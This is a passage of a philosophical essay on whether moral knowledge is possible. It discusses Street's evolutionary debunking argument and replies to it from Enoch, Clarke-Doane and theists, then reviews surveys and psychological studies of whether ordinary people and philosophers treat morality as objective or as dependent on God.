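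The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply to Harman. If you think your moral belief is justified only if it responds to the truth, you have accepted that the truth helps to explain why you hold it. So you can't say you are right that burning the cat is wrong and also say that its wrongness explains nothing. But this reply shows only what you are committed to, and you might still be mistaken about how you formed the belief.

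### The Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street turned this kind of worry into an argument against realism. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value.
2. If there are truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes, either this influence is related to those truths or it isn't.
3. If it isn't, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
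4. If it is, the reason must be that grasping these truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how our values are related to the truth.

Street's evidence for the first step is that our most widespread values are the ones we would expect if natural selection had influenced them. People almost everywhere think that danger is a reason to run away, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to hurt the person who did it. Chimpanzees also tend to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection shaped much older inclinations, which then influenced our moral beliefs. She doesn't claim that we inherit the beliefs themselves. If we had evolved more like lions, men might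 feel that they ought to kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not resent it.

Street admits that this is partly speculation, and says what would follow if it is roughly true. Richard Joyce makes a similar argument. According to Raibley, Pölzler objects to Joyce's argument on the grounds that the capacity to make moral judgements may not be an adaptation. It could be a by-product of intelligence and social instincts, as Darwin thought, just as the ability to write is a by-product of other abilities. This objection does not defeat Street's argument, which requires only that the inclinations evolved.

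For the third step, Street compares natural selection to wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. The obvious reply is that we can steer by thinking about our values and correcting them. Street answers that we can criticise a moral belief only by relying on others, so if most of our beliefs started out wrong, reflection will just test mistaken beliefs against other mistaken ones.

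The fourth step concerns Parfit's suggestion that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. The reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove helps you without revealing any truth about what you ought to do. Believing that you should look after your children likewise helps you leave descendants, whether or not the belief is true, because it gets you to look after them. An animal that doesn't notice a fire may burn to death, but failing to notice a non-natural moral truth carries no such danger. Street's explanation also covers beliefs that many of us now reject, such as that outsiders matter less. The truth of those beliefs can hardly be why our ancestors held them.

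Naturalists seem to have an easier answer. If goodness is a natural property, such as what helps people to flourish, it isn't surprising that we can detect it. Street replies that we would still have to know *which* natural property goodness is. If the answer depends on our attitudes, the view isn't realist in her sense, so she counts Railton's account of what is good for a person as anti-realist. On his account, if Ann changed so much that she wouldn't want a long life even with full information, a long life would no longer be good for her. If the answer doesn't depend on our attitudes, we can ask how evolution could have led us to it.

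In his 2025 book, Timothy Williamson objects to part of this reply. Two communities might use "good" for different natural properties because they have different attitudes, but each could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Their attitudes would affect only which property the word refers to. Clarke-Doane agreed in 2026, but thinks this doesn't help the two communities decide what to do.

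Even if the dilemma works, it may not show that realism is false. In Clarke-Doane's example, a man tells you about a new species of bird, and you then learn that he is a pathological liar. This gives you reason to stop believing what he told you about the bird, but not to conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. So perhaps we should doubt our moral beliefs rather than moral realism. Street thinks it is far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, and would rather give up realism. Someone who finds realism more certain than any particular moral belief could keep realism and doubt those beliefs instead.

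### Survival as a third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists need to explain why our beliefs match moral truths that don't cause them. He rejects Street's claim that our beliefs could match these truths only by luck or because our ancestors detected them. Leibniz compared the mind and the body to two clocks that agree because their maker set them to the same time, though neither affects the other. Enoch thinks our moral beliefs and the moral truth agree in a similar way, but without a maker who arranged it.

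As Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains, Enoch needs a third factor that links our moral beliefs to the moral facts, and he suggests survival. Natural selection favours creatures that try to survive, and those that can form beliefs about value will tend to believe that survival is good. If survival is at least somewhat good, their beliefs will tend to be true, even though selection did not favour those beliefs for being true. Realists can say the same about cooperation, which would explain why so many societies are right to praise it.

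The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth to explain how we know moral truths. People who believe that raiding their neighbours is good, because their ancestors prospered by it, could say that raiding is in fact good, that evolution led them to think so, and that their moral beliefs are therefore reliable. If Enoch's reply is enough to defend our moral beliefs, it seems to be enough to defend theirs too.

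Enoch's defenders can answer that we have to do this everywhere. Biologists explain why our eyes are reliable by describing the predators and food our ancestors needed to see, and they know about these partly by using their own eyes. Nobody can check all their faculties at once without relying on any of them. But eyesight could have failed some tests. If our eyes were wrong, we might reach for a cup and close our hand on nothing. It's hard to say what similar test our moral beliefs could fail.

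If Enoch's reply is meant only to show that realism doesn't undermine itself, he is entitled to suppose that our moral beliefs are roughly true and show that evolution fits with this. But this gives someone who has begun to doubt those beliefs no reason to trust them again. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, reject third-factor replies and other attempts to explain our reliability with as few commitments as possible. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* argues that the charge of begging the question is too quick, but that one way of answering it depends on a disputed theory about when new information undermines a belief.

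### Lions and arithmetic

If we couldn't know moral truths because they don't cause our beliefs, our knowledge of mathematics would be in doubt too. Debunkers usually deny that the argument extends to mathematics. Joyce says we have to assume that 1 + 1 = 2 is true to explain how believing it helped our ancestors. For example, if a creature is hiding in some bushes with one lion to its left and another to its right, and it thinks that one and one make zero, it will walk out and the lions will eat it.

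In *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), Clarke-Doane argued that evolution challenges mathematical realism as much as moral realism. A creature in the bushes is in danger if there is one lion on its left and a different one on its right. We can describe this danger in pure logic, without mentioning numbers. The arithmetical truth that 1 + 1 = 2, however, is about the numbers one and two, which are abstract objects and can't hurt the creature. So it's useful to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 whether or not numbers exist, just as it's useful to believe that we should look after our children whether or not there are moral facts.

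Harman would say that physicists need mathematics, but not ethics, to explain what they observe. Clarke-Doane thinks this may give us a reason to believe in mathematical truths but doesn't explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable, which is what Street asks realists to explain about our moral beliefs.

Clarke-Doane also argues from a principle called *modal security*, which he does not claim to have proved. It holds that information undermines a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both *sensitive* and *safe*. Beliefs are sensitive if we would not hold them were they false, and safe if we could not easily have had false ones. On his argument, the evolutionary story gives us no reason to doubt that our basic moral beliefs are sensitive, because basic moral claims are necessarily true if they are true at all, so there is no possible situation in which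 we believe true ones and they are false. Nor does it give us reason to doubt that they are safe if evolution was bound to give us these beliefs, since we then couldn't easily have had others.

There seem to be counterexamples. Suppose Ann learns that a brain implant makes her believe a complicated theorem, that it could not have made her believe anything else, and that the way it works has nothing to do with mathematics. If the theorem is true, it is necessarily true, so her belief is both sensitive and safe. But she should still stop trusting that belief until she has seen a proof.

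The comparison with mathematics may fail for another reason. Mathematicians can study geometries in which parallel lines behave differently without having to say that only one is true. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, says that practical questions aren't like this, because we have to do one thing or the other. The doctor can't both operate and not operate. But Clarke-Doane thinks only anti-realism about these questions can explain why they need a single answer, so mathematics helps the realist less than it first appears.

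Writers still disagree about how far debunking arguments extend. Guzmán (2026) argues in a dissertation that neither Street nor Joyce has justified using the origins of our moral beliefs to judge whether we should trust them. Guzmán says that debunkers must either explain why their argument applies to morality but not to mathematics and logic, or accept a scepticism so broad that it undermines their own argument. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* replies on behalf of debunkers that we should ask of each subject whether we have an independent reason to trust our judgement. We have one for perception, because predictions based on it succeed. If we have none for some other subject, we should accept that we know less about it than we thought.

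That answer is consistent, but it could undermine the debunker's own argument. A debunker has to use logic to get from facts about evolution to a conclusion about morality, and it's hard to see what reason we could have to trust logic that doesn't itself rely on logic.

### Could God make conscience reliable?

Theists have a seemingly simple answer to Street. If God knows what is good and made human minds, God could have ensured that conscience is right about the important things. Reasonable Faith's *Moral Knowledge and God's Existence* says God can supervise evolution so that our faculties are basically reliable. *Might God Help Explain Moral Knowledge?* adds that nothing in evolutionary theory requires the process to be unguided, so debunkers who assume it is unguided go beyond the science.

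This is also a third-factor explanation, with God as the third factor. One clear advantage over Enoch's is that it could explain why we are right about things that don't help us survive, such as that distant strangers matter. In Moral Apologetics' *Moral Hide-and-Seek*, Hunter Kallay suggests that God might have guided evolution or given people moral insight more directly. On the same site, Adam Lloyd Johnson argues that secular versions leave too much to luck. Wielenberg, for example, thinks our abilities to reason and to suffer give us rights and also lead us to believe we have them. Johnson objects that beings with the same abilities might have had very different beliefs. Wielenberg admits that he isn't sure how lucky we are to have true moral beliefs.

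But the theist has to assume that God wants us to know what is right. A creator might have cared only about our obedience, and given us whatever beliefs would make us obey. If we know that God is good only because conscience tells us what goodness is, then using God's goodness to show that conscience is reliable is circular. Enoch's critics say his argument is circular too. Evolution might also explain why people believe in God. Baker-Hytch, in *Debunking Arguments in Parallel*, compares debunking arguments about morality with those about religion, and notes that philosophers have written much less about the religious ones.

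Believers also disagree about morality, which is surprising if God wanted to make it clear. Kallay mentions Christian disputes about war, the death penalty and eating meat. He answers that the basic principles are clear, that evolution and human freedom may limit how much God can tell us, and that a good teacher doesn't hand out the answers to the homework. The homework analogy is reasonable for a question like whether to tell a friend a white lie, but it is much less convincing for slavery, because Christian slave owners bought and sold people while they had the answer wrong.

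### Abraham and the voice

Revelation could settle these disputes if people could tell what God had revealed, but this is difficult. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant says that Abraham should have doubted the voice he heard, because no human being can identify an infinite God by the senses, even if the voice comes from the sky. So we may never be able to tell that a voice is God's, though we can sometimes tell from what it commands that it isn't.

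Kant thought the same problem applied to scripture. Five years earlier, in his book on religion, he had described an inquisitor about to condemn a man to death for his beliefs, thinking God requires it. The inquisitor relies on texts that people wrote down and interpreted, and they may have made mistakes. He should be more confident that killing someone for his faith is wrong than that God requires it.

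If Kant is right, nobody can accept a command as God's without already having some idea of what a good God would command. The Mu'tazila similarly argued that people must know lying is evil before they can trust a revelation. Revelation can still be useful, just as a student can check that her maths tutor is right about the problems she can do and then trust him on those she can't. But if he told her that two and two make five, she should question everything else he had said.

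Some Christians think revelation doesn't need this kind of test. John Calvin held that scripture carries its own authority, and that the Holy Spirit convinces believers of it. Alvin Plantinga similarly argues that people can know what God has revealed if God designed the process that leads them to believe it, even if they can't prove this to anyone. That could well be true if there is such a God, but it doesn't help Morriston's Abe, who is just as sure that God wants him to torture children. His church could see that he was ill only because its members were willing to judge the command by what they already knew about God and cruelty.

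Natural law theorists have a better reply to Kant, because on their view people don't have to recognise a voice as God's to know what is right. Paul writes in Romans 2:15 that even gentiles who don't have the Jewish law have its requirements written on their hearts. Aquinas thought that everyone knows the most general principles by reason, but that passion and bad habits can corrupt people's grasp of the details. He cites Julius Caesar's report that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong with theft. This was one reason he thought people also needed revelation, which could correct mistakes in their reasoning without being the source of all their morality.

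However, Aquinas's list of natural inclinations, which includes staying alive, raising children and living in society, closely matches the values that Street explains by evolution. A natural law theorist may be happy with this. If what is good for us depends on our nature, then whatever gave us that nature also settled what is good for us, and it is no coincidence that we are drawn to it. But people are also naturally inclined to distrust outsiders. Having an inclination therefore doesn't show that it points to our good, and we need some other way to tell which ones do.

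### Views with less to explain

Street's own constructivism avoids the dilemma because it doesn't require our values to match anything independent of them. But it implies that the coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. Relativists can also easily explain how we know moral facts, since anthropologists can find out what a society accepts. But they give up the idea that a society's deepest standards could be wrong.

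Expressivists mainly need to explain why we have the attitudes we do, and evolution can help with that. But Blackburn also wants to say that cruelty would be wrong whatever evolution had led us to think. If we ask why he is so confident that his attitudes are better than those of creatures who evolved to enjoy cruelty, he will have to point to the victims' pain and say that it matters, which is much like what Enoch says about survival. Expressivists therefore face more of the realist's problem as they adopt more of what realists say.

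Error theorists don't have to explain how we get moral knowledge, because they think there isn't any. They would expect people to disagree about morality and evolution to have shaped moral beliefs, and they don't have to choose between conscience and divine revelation as a source of moral knowledge. But they also have to say that the people who hid slaves from their owners didn't know that slavery was wrong.

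## What do people believe about morality and God?

Most people would probably say that those who hid escaped slaves knew slavery was wrong. Realists often take this as a sign that common sense supports their view, and Mackie, who rejected realism, agreed that in ordinary moral talk people claim to state objective truths. Neither side had much evidence about what ordinary people think. In the past twenty years or so, psychologists have tried to find out, and pollsters have asked people how morality is connected with God. Small changes in the question can produce very different answers.

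### Believing in God and being good

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether someone has to believe in God "in order to be moral and have good values". Evans (2026) gives the results in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary*. Some are below, next to the share of people in each country who told Pew a year or two earlier that they believe in God.

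| Country | Belief in God is necessary to be moral | Believe in God |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 99% | 100% |
| India | 85% | 97% |
| Nigeria | 77% | 100% |
| Mexico | 53% | 94% |
| South Korea | 47% | 47% |
| United States | 31% | 78% |
| Greece | 30% | 80% |
| Poland | 16% | 83% |
| Sweden | 10% | 33% |

Countries with more believers usually have more people who think belief in God is necessary to be moral, but Poland is an exception. At least about two thirds of Poles believe in God but don't think belief is necessary to be moral. South Korea has far fewer believers than Poland, but three times as many people there say belief is necessary. Within a country, religious people are more likely to hold this view. Two thirds of Hungarians who say religion is very important to them hold it, compared with 19% of other Hungarians.

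The share of people in the United States who said that belief in God was necessary to be moral fell from 58% in the late summer of 2002 to 31% in 2025. Pew switched from telephone interviews to online surveys in between, but this explains little of the fall. When it used both methods in September 2019, it got 39% by phone and 36% online. In Germany, the share fell from 37% to 21% in three years, but in India it rose from 70% in 2013 to 85% in 2025.

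These answers don't show what people think *makes* acts right or wrong. William Lane Craig thinks there would be no objective duties without God, but he could say that people don't need to believe in God to be moral, since he thinks plenty of atheists do their duty. An atheist who thinks that only the fear of hell keeps people honest could say that they do need to believe. We can't tell from Pew's question whether most Poles think God's law applies to everyone and that unbelievers can follow it too, or think morality has nothing to do with God.

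People may also trust atheists less than they admit to pollsters. In 2017, Will Gervais and colleagues published a study of more than 3,000 people in 13 countries. Participants read about a man who tortured animals as a child and grew up to murder homeless people. Some were asked whether he was more likely to be a teacher, or a teacher who didn't believe in God. For others, the second option was a religious teacher. The second option can never be more likely, because it describes only some teachers, but people often choose it anyway if it seems to fit the description. They made this mistake about twice as often when the second option was an atheist teacher as when it was a religious one. Even atheist participants made it more often about atheists, although the bias did not appear in every country. The study measured a stereotype about who commits terrible crimes, which someone could hold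 and still think murder would be wrong without God.

### "It depends on the situation"

Pew also asked Americans in 2023–24 whether there are "clear and absolute standards" of right and wrong, or whether right and wrong often depend on the situation. *Religion and views of right and wrong* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% said it depends on the situation and 44% chose absolute standards.

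These answers don't show that most Americans are relativists, because a realist who thinks it is right to lie to a murderer should also say that it depends on the situation. The other answer requires the standards to be *clear*, so someone who thinks hard moral questions have objective answers, but that nobody is sure what they are, doesn't have a good option.

The results by religion also suggest that people don't treat whether moral standards are absolute as a question about God. Members of historically Black Protestant churches were the only religious group in which a majority (57%) said that belief in God is necessary to be moral. But 56% of the same group said that right and wrong often depend on the situation, as did 58% of Muslims and 53% of Catholics. Only evangelical Protestants and Mormons mostly chose absolute standards.

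A third question was about what people rely on to decide between right and wrong. Practical experience and common sense were very or extremely important to 93% of Americans, and logic and reason to 92%, but religious teachings to only 53%. Among highly religious people, 94% rated religious teachings this highly, but the vast majority of them also relied on reason and common sense. That result fits natural law theory, but people who think that God's commands make acts wrong could give the same answers, because they need reason and experience to work out what those commands mean in practice.

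### Is the other person mistaken?

Psychologists who want to know whether people think morality is objective usually describe a disagreement and ask whether both sides could be right. The best-known study of this kind is Goodwin and Darley's *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008). In its first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements, for example that it is morally bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday, that it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar, and that Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. The students said how much they agreed with each one, and whether it was true, false or an opinion. They then learned that someone else sharply disagreed with them about five of the statements. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, or that perhaps neither of them was mistaken.

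Goodwin and Darley scored the answers from 1 to 3. A student got 3 for calling a statement true and the other person mistaken, 2 for doing only one of these, and 1 for doing neither. The average was 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for social conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, they asked 76 people whether there could be a correct answer, instead of whether the statement was true. Ethics scored 2.60 and facts 2.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

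These averages probably overstate how realist the students were. Goodwin and Darley chose statements that each student felt strongly about, and students treated ethical statements as more objective when they agreed with them more strongly. Answers also varied widely by topic. In the first experiment, 61% said it was *true* that robbing the bank was bad, but only 36% said it was true that giving anonymously to charity is good, although they agreed with this nearly as strongly. In the second, 83% thought there could be a correct answer about bank robbery, but only 17% thought so about helping a terminally ill person to die. Only nine of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements.

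Most philosophical theories don't allow for this. If there is no correct answer about assisted dying because morality is a matter of opinion, there shouldn't be one about bank robbery either. Uncertainty may be part of why the students called some things opinions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they were quite sure of some of their tastes and still called them opinions.

Goodwin and Darley also asked whether there could be right and wrong acts if God didn't exist, which is much closer to the question of what grounds morality. In the first two experiments, 39 people included a divine being among the foundations of their ethics and could be classified by their answer to this question. Twenty-seven of them thought there could be right and wrong without God. The other 12, who said there couldn't be or weren't sure, treated ethics as almost completely objective, averaging 2.95.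 The 84 people who didn't base their ethics on God averaged 2.43, which is still nearer to "objective" than to "opinion".

In a third experiment, with 247 students, basing ethics on God predicted objectivist answers better than believing in God did, and political views made no difference. But the 12 people, and the Princeton students as a whole, are a weak basis for generalising. Sarkissian and Phelan report in *Moral Objectivism and a Punishing God* that the link between religious foundations for ethics and objectivism did not appear in some later research.

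A more basic problem with the scoring, as Pölzler (2016) points out in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, is that relativists can also call moral statements true. They can say it is true that robbing banks is wrong and that another member of their society who denies this is mistaken. So a cultural relativist at Princeton could get the maximum score for objectivity.

### Discovered, commanded or invented

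Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed a study to avoid this problem. They recruited 172 Americans, some online and some from the College of Charleston, and explained the difference between making a moral judgement and saying what kind of thing morality is. They tested whether the participants understood the difference, and explained it again to those who didn't. They excluded 55 people for reasons such as rushing or copying their explanations from Wikipedia, leaving 117.

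In one task, participants chose the best metaphor for moral facts. Most (53%) chose "cultural inventions", and another 19% chose "individual inventions". Only 13% said moral facts are "discovered", while 11% chose "divine commandments" and 4% chose "illusions".

Another task improved on the usual disagreement test by asking up to three questions. Participants first considered two people from the same culture who disagree. Anyone who said that one of them must be wrong then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agrees with their own culture. A relativist can say that both are right. Participants who still said that one must be wrong then considered two people whom God had commanded to do different things. The last question separates people who think God's commands settle the matter from those who think it is settled independently of both culture and God.

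Pölzler and Wright classified 77% of the answers about morality in general as anti-realist, and 89% of the answers about particular moral claims. Half of the participants gave consistently anti-realist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones. Participants who were more religious gave more realist answers, but almost entirely because they chose the options that mentioned God. Some of the difference from Goodwin and Darley's results is due to the scoring. If Pölzler and Wright had counted as realists everyone who thought that one of two disagreeing people from the same culture must be wrong, the share of realist answers about particular claims would have risen from 11% to 40%.

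However, the choice of options may have inflated the share of anti-realist answers. When participants chose a theory, four of the six options were anti-realist, so people picking at random would have given anti-realist answers 67% of the time. The actual figure was 68%. The participants weren't all guessing, because some of the anti-realist options were much more popular than others, but we can't conclude much from the total. The options also didn't include the view that moral truths depend on what people *would* accept if they were better informed, so a constructivist or a follower of Firth would have had to choose something else.

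The results for racial discrimination are particularly hard to believe. Participants considered a disagreement about whether it is wrong to refuse to hire a qualified person because of their race. Only 2% of the answers were realist, and 35% implied that both people were right because each person's own beliefs settle the matter. Some Americans may think this, but it doesn't sound like how Americans argue about racism. Perhaps many participants meant something else by their answers.

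### Did people understand the questions?

In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants in such studies don't interpret the questions as the researchers intend. Goodwin and Darley had asked the students in their first experiment to explain why the other person disagreed with them, and excluded seven answers that didn't describe a moral disagreement. Bush and Moss reviewed 100 of the explanations and judged that only 41% clearly described a difference in moral views, while 44% described something else and 15% were unclear. For example, one student didn't describe a moral disagreement, but thought the other person must have been imagining extreme circumstances in which robbing a bank wouldn't be bad.

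People also sometimes say "both could be right" when they mean that they don't know who is right. In one study, James Beebe asked Americans about two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, and 45% said both could be correct. Researchers got similar results in China, Poland and Ecuador. The people who said this probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody can check. It is very unlikely that nearly half of those asked think Caesar both did and didn't drink wine that day. If people answer the same way about abortion, they may look like relativists when they are only unsure.

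Asking people whether moral truth is "objective" is unreliable because many misunderstand the word. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Bush thought that three gave the intended meaning, and Moss thought that none did. About 40% said something closer to the opposite, for example, that moral truth is objective because everyone has a different view of it.

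This test is fairly demanding, because people can often use a concept correctly without being able to define it. Someone who can't explain "objective" might still think that slavery was wrong whatever the slaveholders believed. But the researchers need to know that participants are using this distinction when they answer, and the participants' explanations suggest that many aren't.

*Moral progress, knowledge and error* (Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra, 2022) has a similar problem. Its 409 participants, nearly all of them Americans, said whether progress, knowledge and error in various subjects are possible objectively, only relative to a culture or individual, or not at all. For morality in general, between 45% and 48% chose the objective answer, compared with 78% to 84% for science. The figures for social conventions were slightly higher than for morality.

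But some participants answered these questions about specific statements instead, including that the earth is flat and that the chemical formula for water is H2O. Only 46% of their answers about these scientific statements were that a person could be wrong in the sense of missing an objective truth. They might have meant that nobody could get something so obvious wrong, or the options might have confused them. Either way, a low score for a moral statement on the same test isn't good evidence that people think morality is subjective.

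Explaining the distinctions first, as Pölzler and Wright did, should reduce the confusion. Bush and Moss object that it also changes what the researchers are measuring. After a lesson on metaethics, people may say what they would think if they studied philosophy rather than what they already thought. This matters less if people had no view before the lesson, but in that case the researchers had no common-sense view to measure.

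The most cautious reading of all this research is that people don't consistently treat moral questions as objective or as relative. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), by Moss, Montealegre and colleagues including Bush, describes earlier work this way.

### Does common sense favour realism?

Philosophers care about these results because of an argument that Jonathan Dancy, David Brink and others have made for realism. Moral value seems to people to be part of the world, independent of what they think of it. Things are generally as they seem unless we have reason to think otherwise. So we have some reason to believe in objective moral facts, and it is up to anti-realists to show that there aren't any.

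If most people don't experience morality in this way, the argument fails at its first step. Pölzler and Wright even suggest that anti-realism might deserve the benefit of the doubt instead. The evidence is too weak for that, because many participants seem to have misunderstood the questions, but it does show that realists can't just assume that common sense supports their view.

Brink anticipated this kind of objection. He claimed that people assume realism in their moral practice, whatever they say about it, and said that he wasn't predicting the results of a Gallup poll. For example, people argue about what is right, worry that they have got it wrong, and think that some societies have improved. The distinction between what people do and what they say is reasonable, since people can follow rules of grammar that they would describe wrongly. However, Korsgaard and Blackburn also try to explain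 moral argument, mistakes and progress. The practice favours realism only if their explanations fail, and opinion polls can't show whether they do.

Even if everyone were a realist, this would be weak evidence that realism is true. Most people once thought the sun went round the earth, because that is how it looks. A widespread belief is good evidence when the people who hold it have some way of finding out the truth, and most people have never had a reason to investigate whether moral facts depend on anyone's stance. Equally, a majority of anti-realists wouldn't show that there are no objective moral facts. Relativists have to agree, because they think a society's standards determine whether slavery is wrong, but not whether relativism is true.

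The results could matter more to error theory. If people who say theft is wrong only mean that it is wrong by their society's standards, what they say may well be true, and Mackie was wrong to think they claim more. So error theorists have as much reason as realists to hope that ordinary people think morality is objective.

### Could God make it okay to stomp on someone's foot?

Some psychologists have asked people a version of the Euthyphro question. In *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Reinecke and Solomon (2023) interviewed 129 American children aged four to nine over video. Each child heard about pairs of people who disagreed and said who was right. The interviewer then asked whether God could make the opposite true, and how sure the child was. Some disagreements were about whether it is okay to do things like stomp on someone's foot really hard. Others were about more controversial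 matters, such as stealing food for a hungry person, or physical facts, such as whether germs are smaller than houses.

On average, the children thought God couldn't make it okay to stomp on someone's foot or do other things that nearly all of them considered wrong. Children under seven gave similar answers about physical facts, such as those about germs and houses, so they may just have thought that God can't change very much. Older children, as a group, were undecided about whether God could change physical facts, but fairly confident that God couldn't change basic moral ones and less sure about controversial moral cases.

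This agrees with earlier studies of older children. In some of these, religious children said that stealing would be wrong even if God commanded it. In another, Hindu and Muslim children said that no parent, priest or god could change moral rules such as the one against hitting, but that a religion's own rules applied only to its members. The rabbis in the Talmud made a similar distinction between the law against theft and the ban on eating pork.

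The children might have been saying what God *would* do rather than what God *could* do. Reinecke and Solomon think this is unlikely, partly because older children, who should have learned more about God's goodness, gave similar answers about basic moral rules. But they didn't ask the children to explain their answers, so they can't rule it out.

The children may still think that morality depends on God. Craig and Robert Adams think that duties depend on God, but they deny that a loving God could command cruelty for its own sake. A child who says that God couldn't make it okay to stomp on someone's foot might agree with them, or with a secular realist. The study counts mainly against the idea that children think of morality as a set of rules God could change at will.

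Adults seem to give conflicting answers about whether morality can change. Reinecke and Horne (2018), in *Peoples (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, found that people think it is impossible for basic moral truths, such as that it is wrong to kill someone just for fun, to change. But people also say that God could change them, whether or not they are religious. Reinecke and Horne's paper *Immutable morality* is subtitled "Even God could not change some moral facts", which fits only the first answer.

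These answers may be more consistent than they look. People often call something impossible when they mean that it couldn't happen in the ordinary course of events. Someone can say that walking on water is impossible and still believe that God could make it happen. Others may take "God" to mean a being who can do anything, and answer accordingly. That would explain why unbelievers gave the same answer, and it would mean that the second answer reflects how people understand the word "God" more than what they believe about morality.

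### Hell and objective morality

Sarkissian and Phelan asked whether people's views on morality depend on what kind of God they believe in. In their first study, of 189 American believers, those who believed more strongly in hell were more likely to reject moral relativism. Belief in heaven and how religious people were made no clear difference once the researchers took belief in hell into account. But the connection was weak, as belief in hell on its own accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's views on relativism.

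Two experiments tested which belief might cause the other. In the first, 268 believers unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words like "divine" and "sacred" or words like "punishing" and "revenge". The words made no significant difference to whether they thought morality was objective. When Sarkissian and Phelan looked only at the Christians, Jews and Muslims, those who had seen the religious words scored slightly higher on belief in objectivity, at 4.11 compared with 3.68. They rightly call this result provisional, since they made the comparison after the main test had found no significant effect, the result only just reached statistical significance, and many experiments of this type have been hard to repeat.

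The other experiment had a clearer result. Of 165 believers, some read that many thoughtful people consider morality universal, some read that many consider it relative, and some read about online surveys. The first group then described God as more punishing than the others did, but no less loving. Perhaps thinking about strict moral rules reminds believers of the punishment for breaking them. If so, people's ideas about morality may shape their ideas about God, as Nietzsche and Freud thought.

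The text in that experiment was about whether morality is *universal*, and one statement in the previous experiment was about a single moral code that applies to everyone. A firm believer in hell may like these statements because they imply that nobody is exempt, which is a different claim from morality being objective.

### What philosophers think

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, about 23% of those they contacted. Around 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. About 67% favoured atheism and 19% theism.

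Theists have an obvious reason to be moral realists, so realism is probably more common among them. But even if every theist in the survey was a realist, theists would make up less than a third of the realists. This means that at least roughly 43% of all the philosophers surveyed favoured moral realism without favouring theism. Some of them may have used "realism" in a minimal sense that includes even relativists, so the share who believe in moral facts independent of human stances could be lower.

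A majority of experts is better evidence than a majority of the public, but 62% is far from a consensus. Philosophers' views may also reflect who chooses to study each subject. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (de Cruz, 2018) notes that philosophy of religion has a much higher proportion of theists than other areas of philosophy. The people who know the arguments about God best are therefore unusually likely to believe in God, either because the arguments convinced them or because believers are more interested in the subject. The paper also cites research in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more highly than others did.

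The survey shows that most philosophers who reject God haven't concluded that humans decide what is right and wrong. The most common position among professional philosophers is probably that objective moral facts exist but don't come from God.
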